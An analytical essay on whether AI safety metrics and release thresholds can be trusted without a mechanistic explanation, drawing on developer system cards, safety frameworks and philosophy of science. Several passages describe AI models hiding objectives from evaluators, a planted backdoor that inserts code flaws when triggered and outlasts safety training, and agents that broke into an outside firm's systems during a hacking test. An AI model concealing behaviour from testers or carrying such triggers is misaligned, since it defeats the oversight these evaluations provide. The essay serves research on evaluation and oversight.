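# When a predictive safety metric can be trusted without a mechanistic account

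## Predictive safety metrics and the decisions that rest on them

A predictive safety metric is a measurement that people use in a safety decision because it has correlated with the property that matters. In AI safety, such metrics include scores on tests of dangerous skills, forecasts from past training runs, and alarms on running systems. Companies rely on them to decide whether to release a model, how heavily to guard it, and when to shut it off. They usually don't know what inside the model links the measurement to the danger.

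Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, faced such a decision in September 2026, when it had to choose how to release a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The decision depended partly on a danger threshold that the company calls CB-2. A model reaches this threshold when it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon.

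Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Mythos 5.1, describes two automated tests for this threshold. In one, the model had about two hours to analyse measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences, predict the values of further sequences and design better ones. The firm Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of that group on design and above the 90th on prediction. In the other test, the model had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Using only its background knowledge, it outperformed a simple use of a specialised protein model. Both results exceeded levels that Anthropic treats as notable. The company still placed the model below CB-2, because experts who worked with it found it weak on original ideas and strategy, and prone to mistakes that only a specialist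 would catch.

Anthropic's testers used the model to help draw up plans for dangerous agents, but they did not carry the plans out, because nobody could responsibly have made a weapon to see whether they worked. The scores and the experts' ratings were both proxies for an outcome that Anthropic did not measure. Low scores would have made the decision look easier, but Anthropic would still have needed a reason to rely on them.

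### Metric, target and rule-out claim

The *target* is the property that the decision is about, such as harm once people are using the model. The *metric* is the measurement that stands in for it. The two can differ widely even in routine cases. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass or fail rates. The paper suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But in a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common as those about self-harm. Multiplying gives roughly one answered request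 in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. These figures measure only exposure, and harm also depends on how bad each answer is.

Release decisions often need a *rule-out claim*, the claim that a dangerous property is absent or below a threshold. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do these tasks, and hold the model back if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer it is probably safe to deploy.

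That inference has two joints. Write D for "the model can do the dangerous thing", P for "the model can do the proxy task" and S for "the evaluators saw it succeed". Failure on the test rules out the danger only if both of these hold:

- D implies P: there is no route to the danger that bypasses the proxy task.
- P implies S: the evaluators drew out everything the model can do.

If D implies P and P implies S, then the absence of S rules out P, and therefore D. A past correlation between P and D does not by itself establish that D implies P. If every model so far had acquired both abilities at about the same size, the correlation would be perfect, but a later model might still acquire the dangerous ability, D, without P.

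Mythos 5.1 passed its proxy tasks, so this argument no longer applied to it. Success at one necessary step does not show that a model can do the remaining steps, which is why Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the decision. The decision therefore relied more on human judgement. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. These ratings are also a metric, and relying on them requires an explanation of why ratings from this kind of exercise should track what a determined team could achieve over months.

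### How developers make a language model, and what they measure

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in stages. During *pretraining* the model works through an enormous body of text, for Mythos 5.1 a mix of web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the training program adjusts the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Pretraining loss* is the average error over N tokens:

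L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding text)

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.08 corresponds to a perplexity of 8, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Later training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This can raise a model's capability without lowering its pretraining loss, so measurements from pretraining may not reflect the gain. Companies treat reinforcement learning itself as hazardous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain frontier training after agents running a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside firm. The company held back some larger reinforcement learning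 runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements for their training environments.

Developers then add safeguards around the finished model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic released the same model, with identical weights, as Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and as Claude Fable 5.1, which has stronger safeguards, for everyone else.

Three kinds of measurement often inform decisions about AI systems. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, and developers use it to decide which safeguards a release needs. A *scaling law* is a curve fitted to show how a model's loss or score varies with its size, data or computing power. Developers use it to decide how large a training run to start and what to prepare before the run ends. An *anomaly detector* flags inputs or internal states unlike those seen in normal operation, and its alarms help determine whether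 a running system should continue or be stopped for review.

### From scores to thresholds

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that connect levels of capability to protective measures. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, does this in a table. One row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons (CB-1 in the system cards). For these models, Anthropic plans classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft. The row for CB-2 extends equally strong protections to a wider set of uses. The row for automated research has a nearly numerical criterion, which is that AI progress is observed or expected to be twice as fast as before and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

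These thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, rather than scores on a test. Anthropic states in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. In practice, the company sets a notable level for each test, such as 0.80 on two long virology tasks (Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87), and weighs the results together with the experts' reports.

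In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the most recent CB-2 decision, on the successor model Mythos 5.2, but complains that such marginal decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He has a point, because outsiders cannot check an unwritten rule. But a fixed number does not solve the problem by itself. If Anthropic had treated its notable levels as the threshold, Mythos 5.1 would have crossed CB-2 on both automated tests, against the judgement of the experts who had used it.

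Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm and has evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The framework requires a causal account of the link between capability and harm, but not of the link between evaluation and capability. Whether it should require both is part of a wider dispute over mechanisms in science. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

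A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High, which requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical, which also requires them during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release with strengthened protections. Anthropic's first policy was stricter as written. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. A score therefore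 helps a company choose among several degrees of protection, the most severe of which is withholding the model.

### Three uses of a metric

People can use the same score to describe the tested models, to predict the behavior of new models of the same kind, or to predict the behavior of models that are built or used differently. These uses need different evidence, but people can shift between them without noticing when they write sentences such as "the evaluation shows low risk."

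Description is the least demanding, but even then the model described may not be the one released. Anthropic's red-teamers, who probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous help, generally worked with a closely related earlier version that lacked training to refuse harmful requests. The company suspects that this version showed some weaknesses more strongly than the final one, so it modestly lowered its confidence.

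Current rule-out claims rely heavily on prediction for models of the same kind. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It still judged Mythos 5 likely unable to automate multi-week frontier research projects fully and reliably, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. In its November summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was again uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

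The biological judgements rely on earlier ones in the same way. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then found that Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 supported the same conclusion partly by noting that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Each model went through new tests, but a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over into every comparison that starts from it, and small differences between successive models can add up.

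The most demanding use of a metric is prediction for models that are built or used differently from those tested. A developer may shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, give a model tools that it lacked during testing, or run many copies together. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which could make forecasts based on the amount of training inaccurate. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes experience with earlier models as an argument for low risk, and sudden change with scale as a limitation.

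A *regime* is the range of conditions (models, training methods, inputs, incentives) over which one relation between metric and target holds. A *regime shift* takes the system outside that range, sometimes while the metric's readings still look normal. Nobody can tell from a model's name or version number which regime it is in. Calling a new model "the same kind" assumes that the old relation holds for it, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

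### The price of each mistake

A safety metric can wrongly rate a dangerous model as safe or a safe model as dangerous. The first error lets a dangerous model through with too little protection, and the people harmed are mostly outsiders. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The second error wastes time and money and holds up useful work. The Astra case gives an idea of how much, although OpenAI had good grounds for its designation there. The company delayed parts of development and release over several weeks, and it warned that its monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

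A simple calculation shows how the two costs enter the decision. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous property, given everything the metric has shown. Let A be the cost of a false "safe" and B the cost of a false "dangerous". If correct decisions cost nothing, treating the model as safe has the lower expected cost only when

p × A < (1 − p) × B, or p < B / (A + B).

If wrongly rating a model safe is a thousand times as bad as wrongly rating it unsafe, release is justified only when p, the probability that a model rated safe is actually unsafe, is below about one in a thousand. A metric that is right 95 times in 100 may be excellent for choosing which models to examine more closely but inadequate as the sole basis for release. Most benchmarks do not provide the quantities this calculation needs. Only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels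 of severity.

Developers can also add safeguards that should limit the damage if a safety judgement is wrong, so that less depends on the judgement being right. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, although it had placed both models below CB-2. Such safeguards can block researchers with legitimate projects, who are likely to notice at once when a classifier stops them. A mistaken judgement that a model is safe may stay hidden until someone exploits the model, so a company can easily learn from the first kind of error and not the second.

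### The question

A *mechanistic account* would explain which parts and processes make a metric and its target move together, and therefore when they would stop doing so. Nobody has such an account for most of the measurements above. Suppose a metric has tracked its target closely in every model so far, nobody has a mechanistic account of why, and a decision is due on the next model. Which conditions justify acting on the metric, given how the decision uses it and the consequences of being wrong in each direction?

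## Whether trust in a metric requires a mechanism

In medicine, philosophers of science were debating whether a prediction needs a known mechanism long before anyone asked this about AI. Some hold that a correlation, however long it has lasted, does not justify a prediction about a new case until someone can explain what produces it. Others hold that a method that keeps giving right answers can be trusted even if nobody knows why it works. Both views have defenders in AI safety, but the dispute there is often confused because people ask for "a mechanism" without specifying what it should explain or how much of it they need to know.

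### What a mechanistic account has to explain

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly turn a given starting state into a given end state. Entities are things with properties, and activities are what those things do. Much of the modern literature starts from this definition. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. In a complete description, each stage brings about the next without a break. If a biologist writes the process as A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity they can name, such as releasing or binding.

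A mechanistic account supports claims about cases nobody has observed. For example, someone who knows how cells build proteins can work out what changing a single DNA base would do to the protein, provided the rest of the process runs as usual.

The philosopher James Woodward put a similar idea in terms of experiments. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reproduces, a model of a mechanism has to meet four conditions:

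- It describes an organised set of parts.
- The behaviour of each part follows a generalisation that is invariant under interventions.
- Each of these generalisations could change without changing the others.
- Together they show how the overall output would vary if someone altered a part or its input.

An intervention, in Woodward's sense, changes one variable in a way that can affect a second variable only through the first. A relation is invariant if it holds under such changes, at least within some range. Barometer readings predict storms, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, because falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. The barometer still predicts storms very well in its usual place, but if a climber carries a working barometer up a mountain, the needle will fall even in fine weather. Someone with only a record of past readings and storms would expect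 rain. Knowing that the needle responds to pressure, and that pressure falls with height, is enough to predict the false alarm without having seen one.

Most safety metrics resemble barometers. A test score does not cause harm, but the score and the harm have common causes in the model. Let C stand for the model's abilities and dispositions, M for the metric and T for the target:

M = f(C, test conditions)
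T = g(C, conditions of use)

M keeps predicting T as before if f and g keep their form and conditions stay within their previous range. A mechanistic account of the metric therefore has to cover both functions, explaining how abilities turn into scores and how they turn into harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and relevance to that phenomenon decides what belongs in the mechanism. Here the phenomenon is that metric and target move together. A complete account of how a model answers a virology question would explain the score but leave out the steps from a good answer to a weapon. OpenAI's framework has the opposite gap, because it leaves out how capability turns into a score.

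### Four degrees of knowledge

People can understand a mechanism to different degrees. Suppose a company wants to use a model's score on a hacking test to judge whether the model could break into real computer networks.

| What people know | What that looks like for the hacking test | What they can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correlation | Models with higher scores have also broken into more real systems in controlled trials | The next model, if nothing relevant has changed |
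| A causal relation stable under intervention | Researchers take security material out of the training data, and scores and break-ins fall together; they put it back, and both rise | The effect of changes like those they have tried |
| Partial mechanism | They also find that the model uses the same steps to spot a flaw in the test and in real software, but cannot explain how it plans a long attack | Some of the conditions under which the score would mislead |
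| Full mechanism | They can trace every step from training to the score and from training to the break-in | In principle, every condition under which the two would separate |

Researchers can establish a stable causal relation without looking inside the model. A randomised drug trial, for example, shows that the drug changes the outcome but not how. Many arguments about mechanisms overlook this kind of knowledge. People defend "mere correlation" with examples in which somebody had intervened many times, or attack it as though the only alternative were a complete account of the mechanism.

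### The case for requiring a mechanism

The best-known version of the requirement concerns causes in medicine. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish a causal claim, researchers normally have to show both that the supposed cause changes how often the effect occurs and that some mechanism connects the two. Each kind of evidence covers a weakness in the other, since a correlation may come from a hidden common cause, and a plausible mechanism may make no overall difference because another process cancels it out.

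The usual historical example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in Vienna in the 1840s that far fewer women died of childbed fever once doctors disinfected their hands. Many of his colleagues rejected the finding, partly because he could not explain to their satisfaction how hands carried the disease. The thesis describes their reasoning well, but the example is a poor argument for it, because women kept dying while doctors waited for an explanation. Phyllis Illari later pointed out that the thesis, on its best reading, requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it.

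Russo and Williamson were also writing about causes, and a metric only has to predict. To turn their thesis into a requirement on safety metrics, somebody has to add an argument of roughly this form:

1. A release decision uses the metric to draw a conclusion about something outside the record, such as a new model or a new group of users.
2. That conclusion needs some reason to believe that whatever made the metric track the target is still at work.
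3. The record cannot supply this reason, because it would look the same whether or not the old process was still at work.
4. Only a mechanistic account can supply it.

If all four premises hold, nobody should trust a metric outside its record without a mechanistic account. Two of the premises are hard to dispute, namely that decisions reach beyond the record and that this requires some justification. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the other two, which concern what the record can show and whether a mechanism is the only remedy.

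On what the record can show, the most direct recent argument is that of Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They compare a model that hides a property whenever evaluators test it with a model that never had the property. Both leave the same record of answers, so the record cannot show which of the two a company has built. In terms of probabilities:

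odds of hidden property after testing = odds before testing × P(record | hidden) / P(record | absent)

If both models would certainly produce this record, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. More tests of the same kind would not change them either.

The argument applies fully only to a model that never reveals its hidden objective in testing. Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it in 1% of tests, independently each time. It would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. If a model without a hidden objective always passes, then passing all 300 would cut the odds of a hidden objective about twentyfold. How close real models come to perfect concealment is an empirical question, and the answer could change with each generation.

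A model can hide unsafe behaviour without planning to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Tests that gave the year as 2023 would not have exposed this behaviour, however many were run. Standard safety training failed to remove it, and training against provocative inputs often made the model better at concealing it. Later researchers found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, with an AUROC above 0.99 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1). The internals therefore held information that a run of harmless outputs did not.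 The result is less encouraging than it looks because researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to search for.

Seth and Sankarapu do not extend their argument to every safety claim. They sort claims by the evidence each one needs:

| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on bias or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
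| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

It is reasonable to accept behavioural evidence that a capability is present, because a model that has done something can do it. Bias and robustness are patterns of behaviour, so testers can sample them directly, but applying the results to deployment assumes that the model behaves the same way there as in testing. A model able to hide an objective could also hide a bias. The table is sound if models do not tend to hide biases, which is plausible today but is an assumption about models' internals.

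The table has no row for the *absence* of a capability, which is what most rule-out claims assert. In their text, Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for "narrow capability bounds" but not for limits on catastrophic capability. Barez and colleagues list the absence of a capability among the things that most need mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm presence. The distinction between narrow and catastrophic capabilities is defensible because of how many possibilities the tests must cover, not because of how severe the harm is. A narrow skill can be exercised in few ways, so a set of tests may cover them all. But somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe can try many routes, and it is far harder to show that every route depends on the tested tasks.

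The argument's weakest premise is that only a mechanism can justify trusting a metric beyond its record. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without mechanistic evidence, or if evidence from model internals proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Interventions from outside the model can also show which changes break the link between metric and target. The argument therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that trusting a metric beyond its record requires some evidence the record does not contain, and a mechanistic account is one way to get it.

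### The case for relying on the record

The opposing view draws on *reliabilism*, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes for thousands of years before anyone understood the retina. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes internalists, who require that people can access and state their reasons for a belief, from externalists, who accept a reliable process even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

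Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory in 2018 to computer simulations with far more steps than any person could follow. Their *computational reliabilism* bases trust on four things: checks that the program is correct and matches reality, tests of whether its results hold when its assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. According to Oh's summary, Durán's later version groups the indicators of reliability into the technical robustness of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and the social process by which scientific communities come to accept it.

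The kind of trust Durán and Formanek describe requires more than a correlation. Engineers who simulate a bridge can check that the program solves the right equations, which come from physics. Evaluators of a language model have no such equations to check, so they lack one of the indicators that support trust in simulations. Acceptance by a community is also weaker evidence when many of its members work for companies whose products depend on the verdict. Evaluators can still come to trust a safety metric in this way, but they start with fewer of the indicators.

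Alex London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that requiring explanations from diagnostic AI would hold it to a standard that medicine itself does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium for mood disorders for decades although its action is still uncertain. Medical theories are also often incomplete or wrong. London concluded that regulators should instead demand careful proof of accuracy for a specific use.

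Aspirin supports part of this conclusion. Doctors were right to rely on it for pain. Records also led epidemiologists in the early 1980s to link it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Scientists had known for about a decade how aspirin relieves pain, but that knowledge had not led them to expect this danger. Doctors had more than a correlation to go on, however, because they had given the drug to millions of people and seen what followed. Human bodies also changed very little over that century, while AI developers alter their models every few months. Seth and Sankarapu make a related point about aviation and medical devices, where regulators rely heavily on testing. Engineers in those fields have comparatively good descriptions of how products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product can meet. Nobody has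 yet established such limits for the most advanced AI.

Another objection is that there is no mechanism to find, at least in a form that people could use. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed so large a model. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where the danger often arises.

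Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, barely changed in one study when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another set of sentences. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

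These failures are serious, but they do not show that safety work can do without mechanisms. An account of why one metric tracks one target does not have to compress the whole model. The point about unusual cases also applies to track records, which contain few of them. Representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, also relies on the model's internals. It identifies patterns of activity spread across many neurons, then amplifies or suppresses them to change what the model does. Such patterns could count as parts of a mechanism under the broad definition that most philosophers of mechanism now accept, much as meteorologists explain storms with fronts and pressure systems. The essay makes a good case against requiring an account at the level of single neurons, but its case against requiring any account is weaker.

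### Which cases the record covers

Reliabilists have their own problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). The process behind any single judgement belongs to many types at once, and these types have different success rates, so nobody can say how reliable the process is without first choosing a type.

Suppose a test has rated 40 models safe and 37 of them turned out to be safe, a success rate of 92.5%. Thirty of the models got their abilities mainly from pretraining, and the test was right about all of them. The other ten went through heavy reinforcement learning, and the test was right about seven. If the next model has also had heavy reinforcement learning, 70% looks like the better estimate, although it rests on only ten cases. If that model is also the first that can keep notes between sessions, none of the earlier models match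 it exactly. A company that wants to release it could still truthfully quote the overall rate of 92.5%.

People know from everyday experience which differences matter for eyesight, such as distance and light. Safety evaluators have no comparable experience. Schuster and Boge (2025) say in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that extensive testing may partly make up for a lack of understanding, but that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and varied enough. For example, tests in twenty languages add variety only if language affects the result. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of what the metric depends on before calling the evidence varied.

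The reliabilist can answer that everyone has this problem, as the philosopher Michael Bishop argued in 2010. Somebody who claims that a mechanism operates "in models of this kind" also has to choose a kind. Evaluators can also find out which differences matter, without a theory of how the models work internally, by dividing the record by model size, training method or tools and checking whether the success rate changes. This works for differences among past models, but it cannot reveal the effect of a feature that none of them had.

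A track record must contain outcomes as well as scores, and in practice the outcomes may be unavailable. Anthropic has judged that its models fall below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but nobody could responsibly test those judgements against outcomes. The absence of a known attack is weak evidence that they are correct, because few people may have tried and safeguards may have stopped those who did. A reliabilist therefore cannot yet say whether the process behind these judgements is reliable.

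### Whether a known mechanism carries over

Knowing a mechanism does not remove the need to generalise. Daniel Steel discussed the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). A toxicologist wants to use rats to learn whether a chemical causes cancer in people. This works only if the relevant mechanism is similar in both species. But if the toxicologist already knew the human mechanism well enough to be sure the two were similar, the rats would be unnecessary.

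The same difficulty arises between AI models. If researchers work out exactly why a hacking score predicts real break-ins for one model, they can apply that explanation to its successor only if they know the successor works the same way. If they have to analyze the successor's internal workings to find out, the explanation of the older model has saved them little work.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages at which the two cases are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats far more readily than in mice. To decide which animal was the better guide to humans, toxicologists compared how the three species break the poison down and how much it damages their DNA. People resembled rats more than mice at the important steps, so toxicologists could choose without knowing the whole human mechanism. An AI evaluator could likewise check one or two steps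 in a new model instead of all of them. Developers have a large advantage here because they can examine the internals of every new model and experiment on it freely. But Steel's method requires knowing where differences are likely. Toxicologists can draw on a long history of comparing species, while the comparative study of AI models has barely begun.

A mechanistic account can also be wrong while fitting everything observed so far. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a network to predict a natural phenomenon and then explain the network to learn about nature. Reliability is how well the network's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the network. Neither measures whether the network works the way nature does, so even perfect scores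 on both would not establish the structure of the phenomenon. Explanations of a metric have the same limitation, because two accounts may make the same predictions for every model tested so far but different predictions for the next one.

Oh and Jin agree with the reliabilist that, when the aim is prediction, someone may justifiably believe an output is roughly right without any account of why. Their objection concerns claims about structure. A safety metric is a tool for prediction, so on their view its record can justify trusting it, but cannot establish a mechanism that people then use to extend the metric to new conditions.

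Research on small networks shows that a careful mechanistic account can easily fail. Barez and colleagues describe the case of networks trained on group operations, which can represent, among other things, how rotations combine. In 2023, one team published an explanation of the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. These networks were tiny and the mathematics was fully understood, so accounts of large language models deserve less confidence than the first team's explanation did.

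Defenders of mechanisms can reply that they have evidence from interventions as well as predictive success. In *activation patching*, researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes as their account implies. A list of past scores cannot contain this kind of evidence. It rules out many rival explanations, but never all of them, because researchers can try only so many interventions. As the barometer example suggests, a partial and fallible account can still be useful because it gives people a particular condition to check, such as altitude, before they rely on the reading.

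### What interpretability can supply in late 2026

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and *circuits*, groups of connected components that together carry out a step of the computation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. They have extracted millions of features from large models this way.

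The survey by Barez and colleagues describes several limits of mechanistic methods. Many of the features they extract may have no causal role in what the model does. Most methods for finding circuits explain why the model produced one particular token, while dangerous behaviour usually unfolds over thousands. Training one of the newer tools on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the leading models are much larger. When researchers gave automated auditing agents a set of mechanistic tools, the agents did not clearly do better than with behavioural tests alone. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it, because other parts of the network may take over when researchers disable one.

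Seth and Sankarapu cite more favourable results. In a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools and access to the data uncovered a model's hidden objective much more successfully than a team with neither, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed. They also cite simple classifiers that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in staged scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It is doubtful that such a classifier, called a *probe*, amounts to a mechanistic account, since it can detect a pattern without explaining it.

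Their own proposal is a trial of three kinds of internal evidence together. For a narrow claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help with making biological weapons, a developer would supply:

- a probe that recognises the relevant requests from the model's activations, with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
- a patching experiment that identifies components without which the refusals break down;
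- a comparison showing that this structure appeared during safety training and not before.

An independent verifier would repeat all three methods inside a sealed computing environment and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Because the methods have different weaknesses, agreement among them is better evidence than any one alone. They estimate that probes and small patching experiments are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not feasible for models above roughly 400 billion. If the trial fails, they want governments to narrow the claims developers are asked to prove rather than accept weaker evidence for the same claims.

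Interpretability is least able to support the claims its advocates most want it for, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. To establish that, researchers would have to search the whole model and recognise the objective wherever it appeared. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%, so they recommend that the team report only that it found nothing among the components it examined. A harmless model and one with a dangerous circuit in the unexamined part would give the same result. Internal searches still add evidence, since a model that can control its answers in a test may be less able to control its activations. But Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis, and they call the assumption that mechanistic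 understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

These methods also explain, at best, how a model produces its answers, so they are relevant to C and parts of f. Whether an answer leads to actual harm depends on the people who use the model, their skills and equipment, and the defences they meet, all of which are outside the network.

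## How much a clean record proves while conditions stay the same

A clean test record supports conclusions about a model's future behaviour without any mechanistic account, as long as the model and its safeguards stay the same, users send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, and nothing else relevant changes. Anyone can calculate how strong those conclusions are. They are often weaker than a long list of passed tests suggests, and the usual calculation overstates their strength when the tests, or the models, are too similar.

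### The rule of three

Testers send a model n prompts and see no harmful answer. Let p be the true rate at which the model answers such prompts harmfully. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with a clean run is the one at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

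For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 1%. A clean record on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a later note in a medical journal, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. AI evaluators who use standard software can make the same mistake as the surgeons and conclude from a clean record that the risk is zero. The bootstrap, a common method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. If the results are all zeros, every resample is too, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. *New Evidence,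 Same Choice* (2026), which tests how models choose physics experiments, warns that such an interval is degenerate and does not mean the rate is certain to be zero.

The chance that this particular model is below a 95% bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) shows that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 520 clean trials, one common choice gives an expected harm rate of 1 in 522 and another gives 1 in 1,042. The paper recommends using any real information available, and warns that cautious upper bounds can cause problems in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes one reason, which is that pessimism compounds. If a disaster requires two independent failures and each has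 a clean record of 300 trials, multiplying the two bounds of about 1 in 100 gives 1 in 10,000. But if both rates were really that high, both records would be clean only about once in 400 times.

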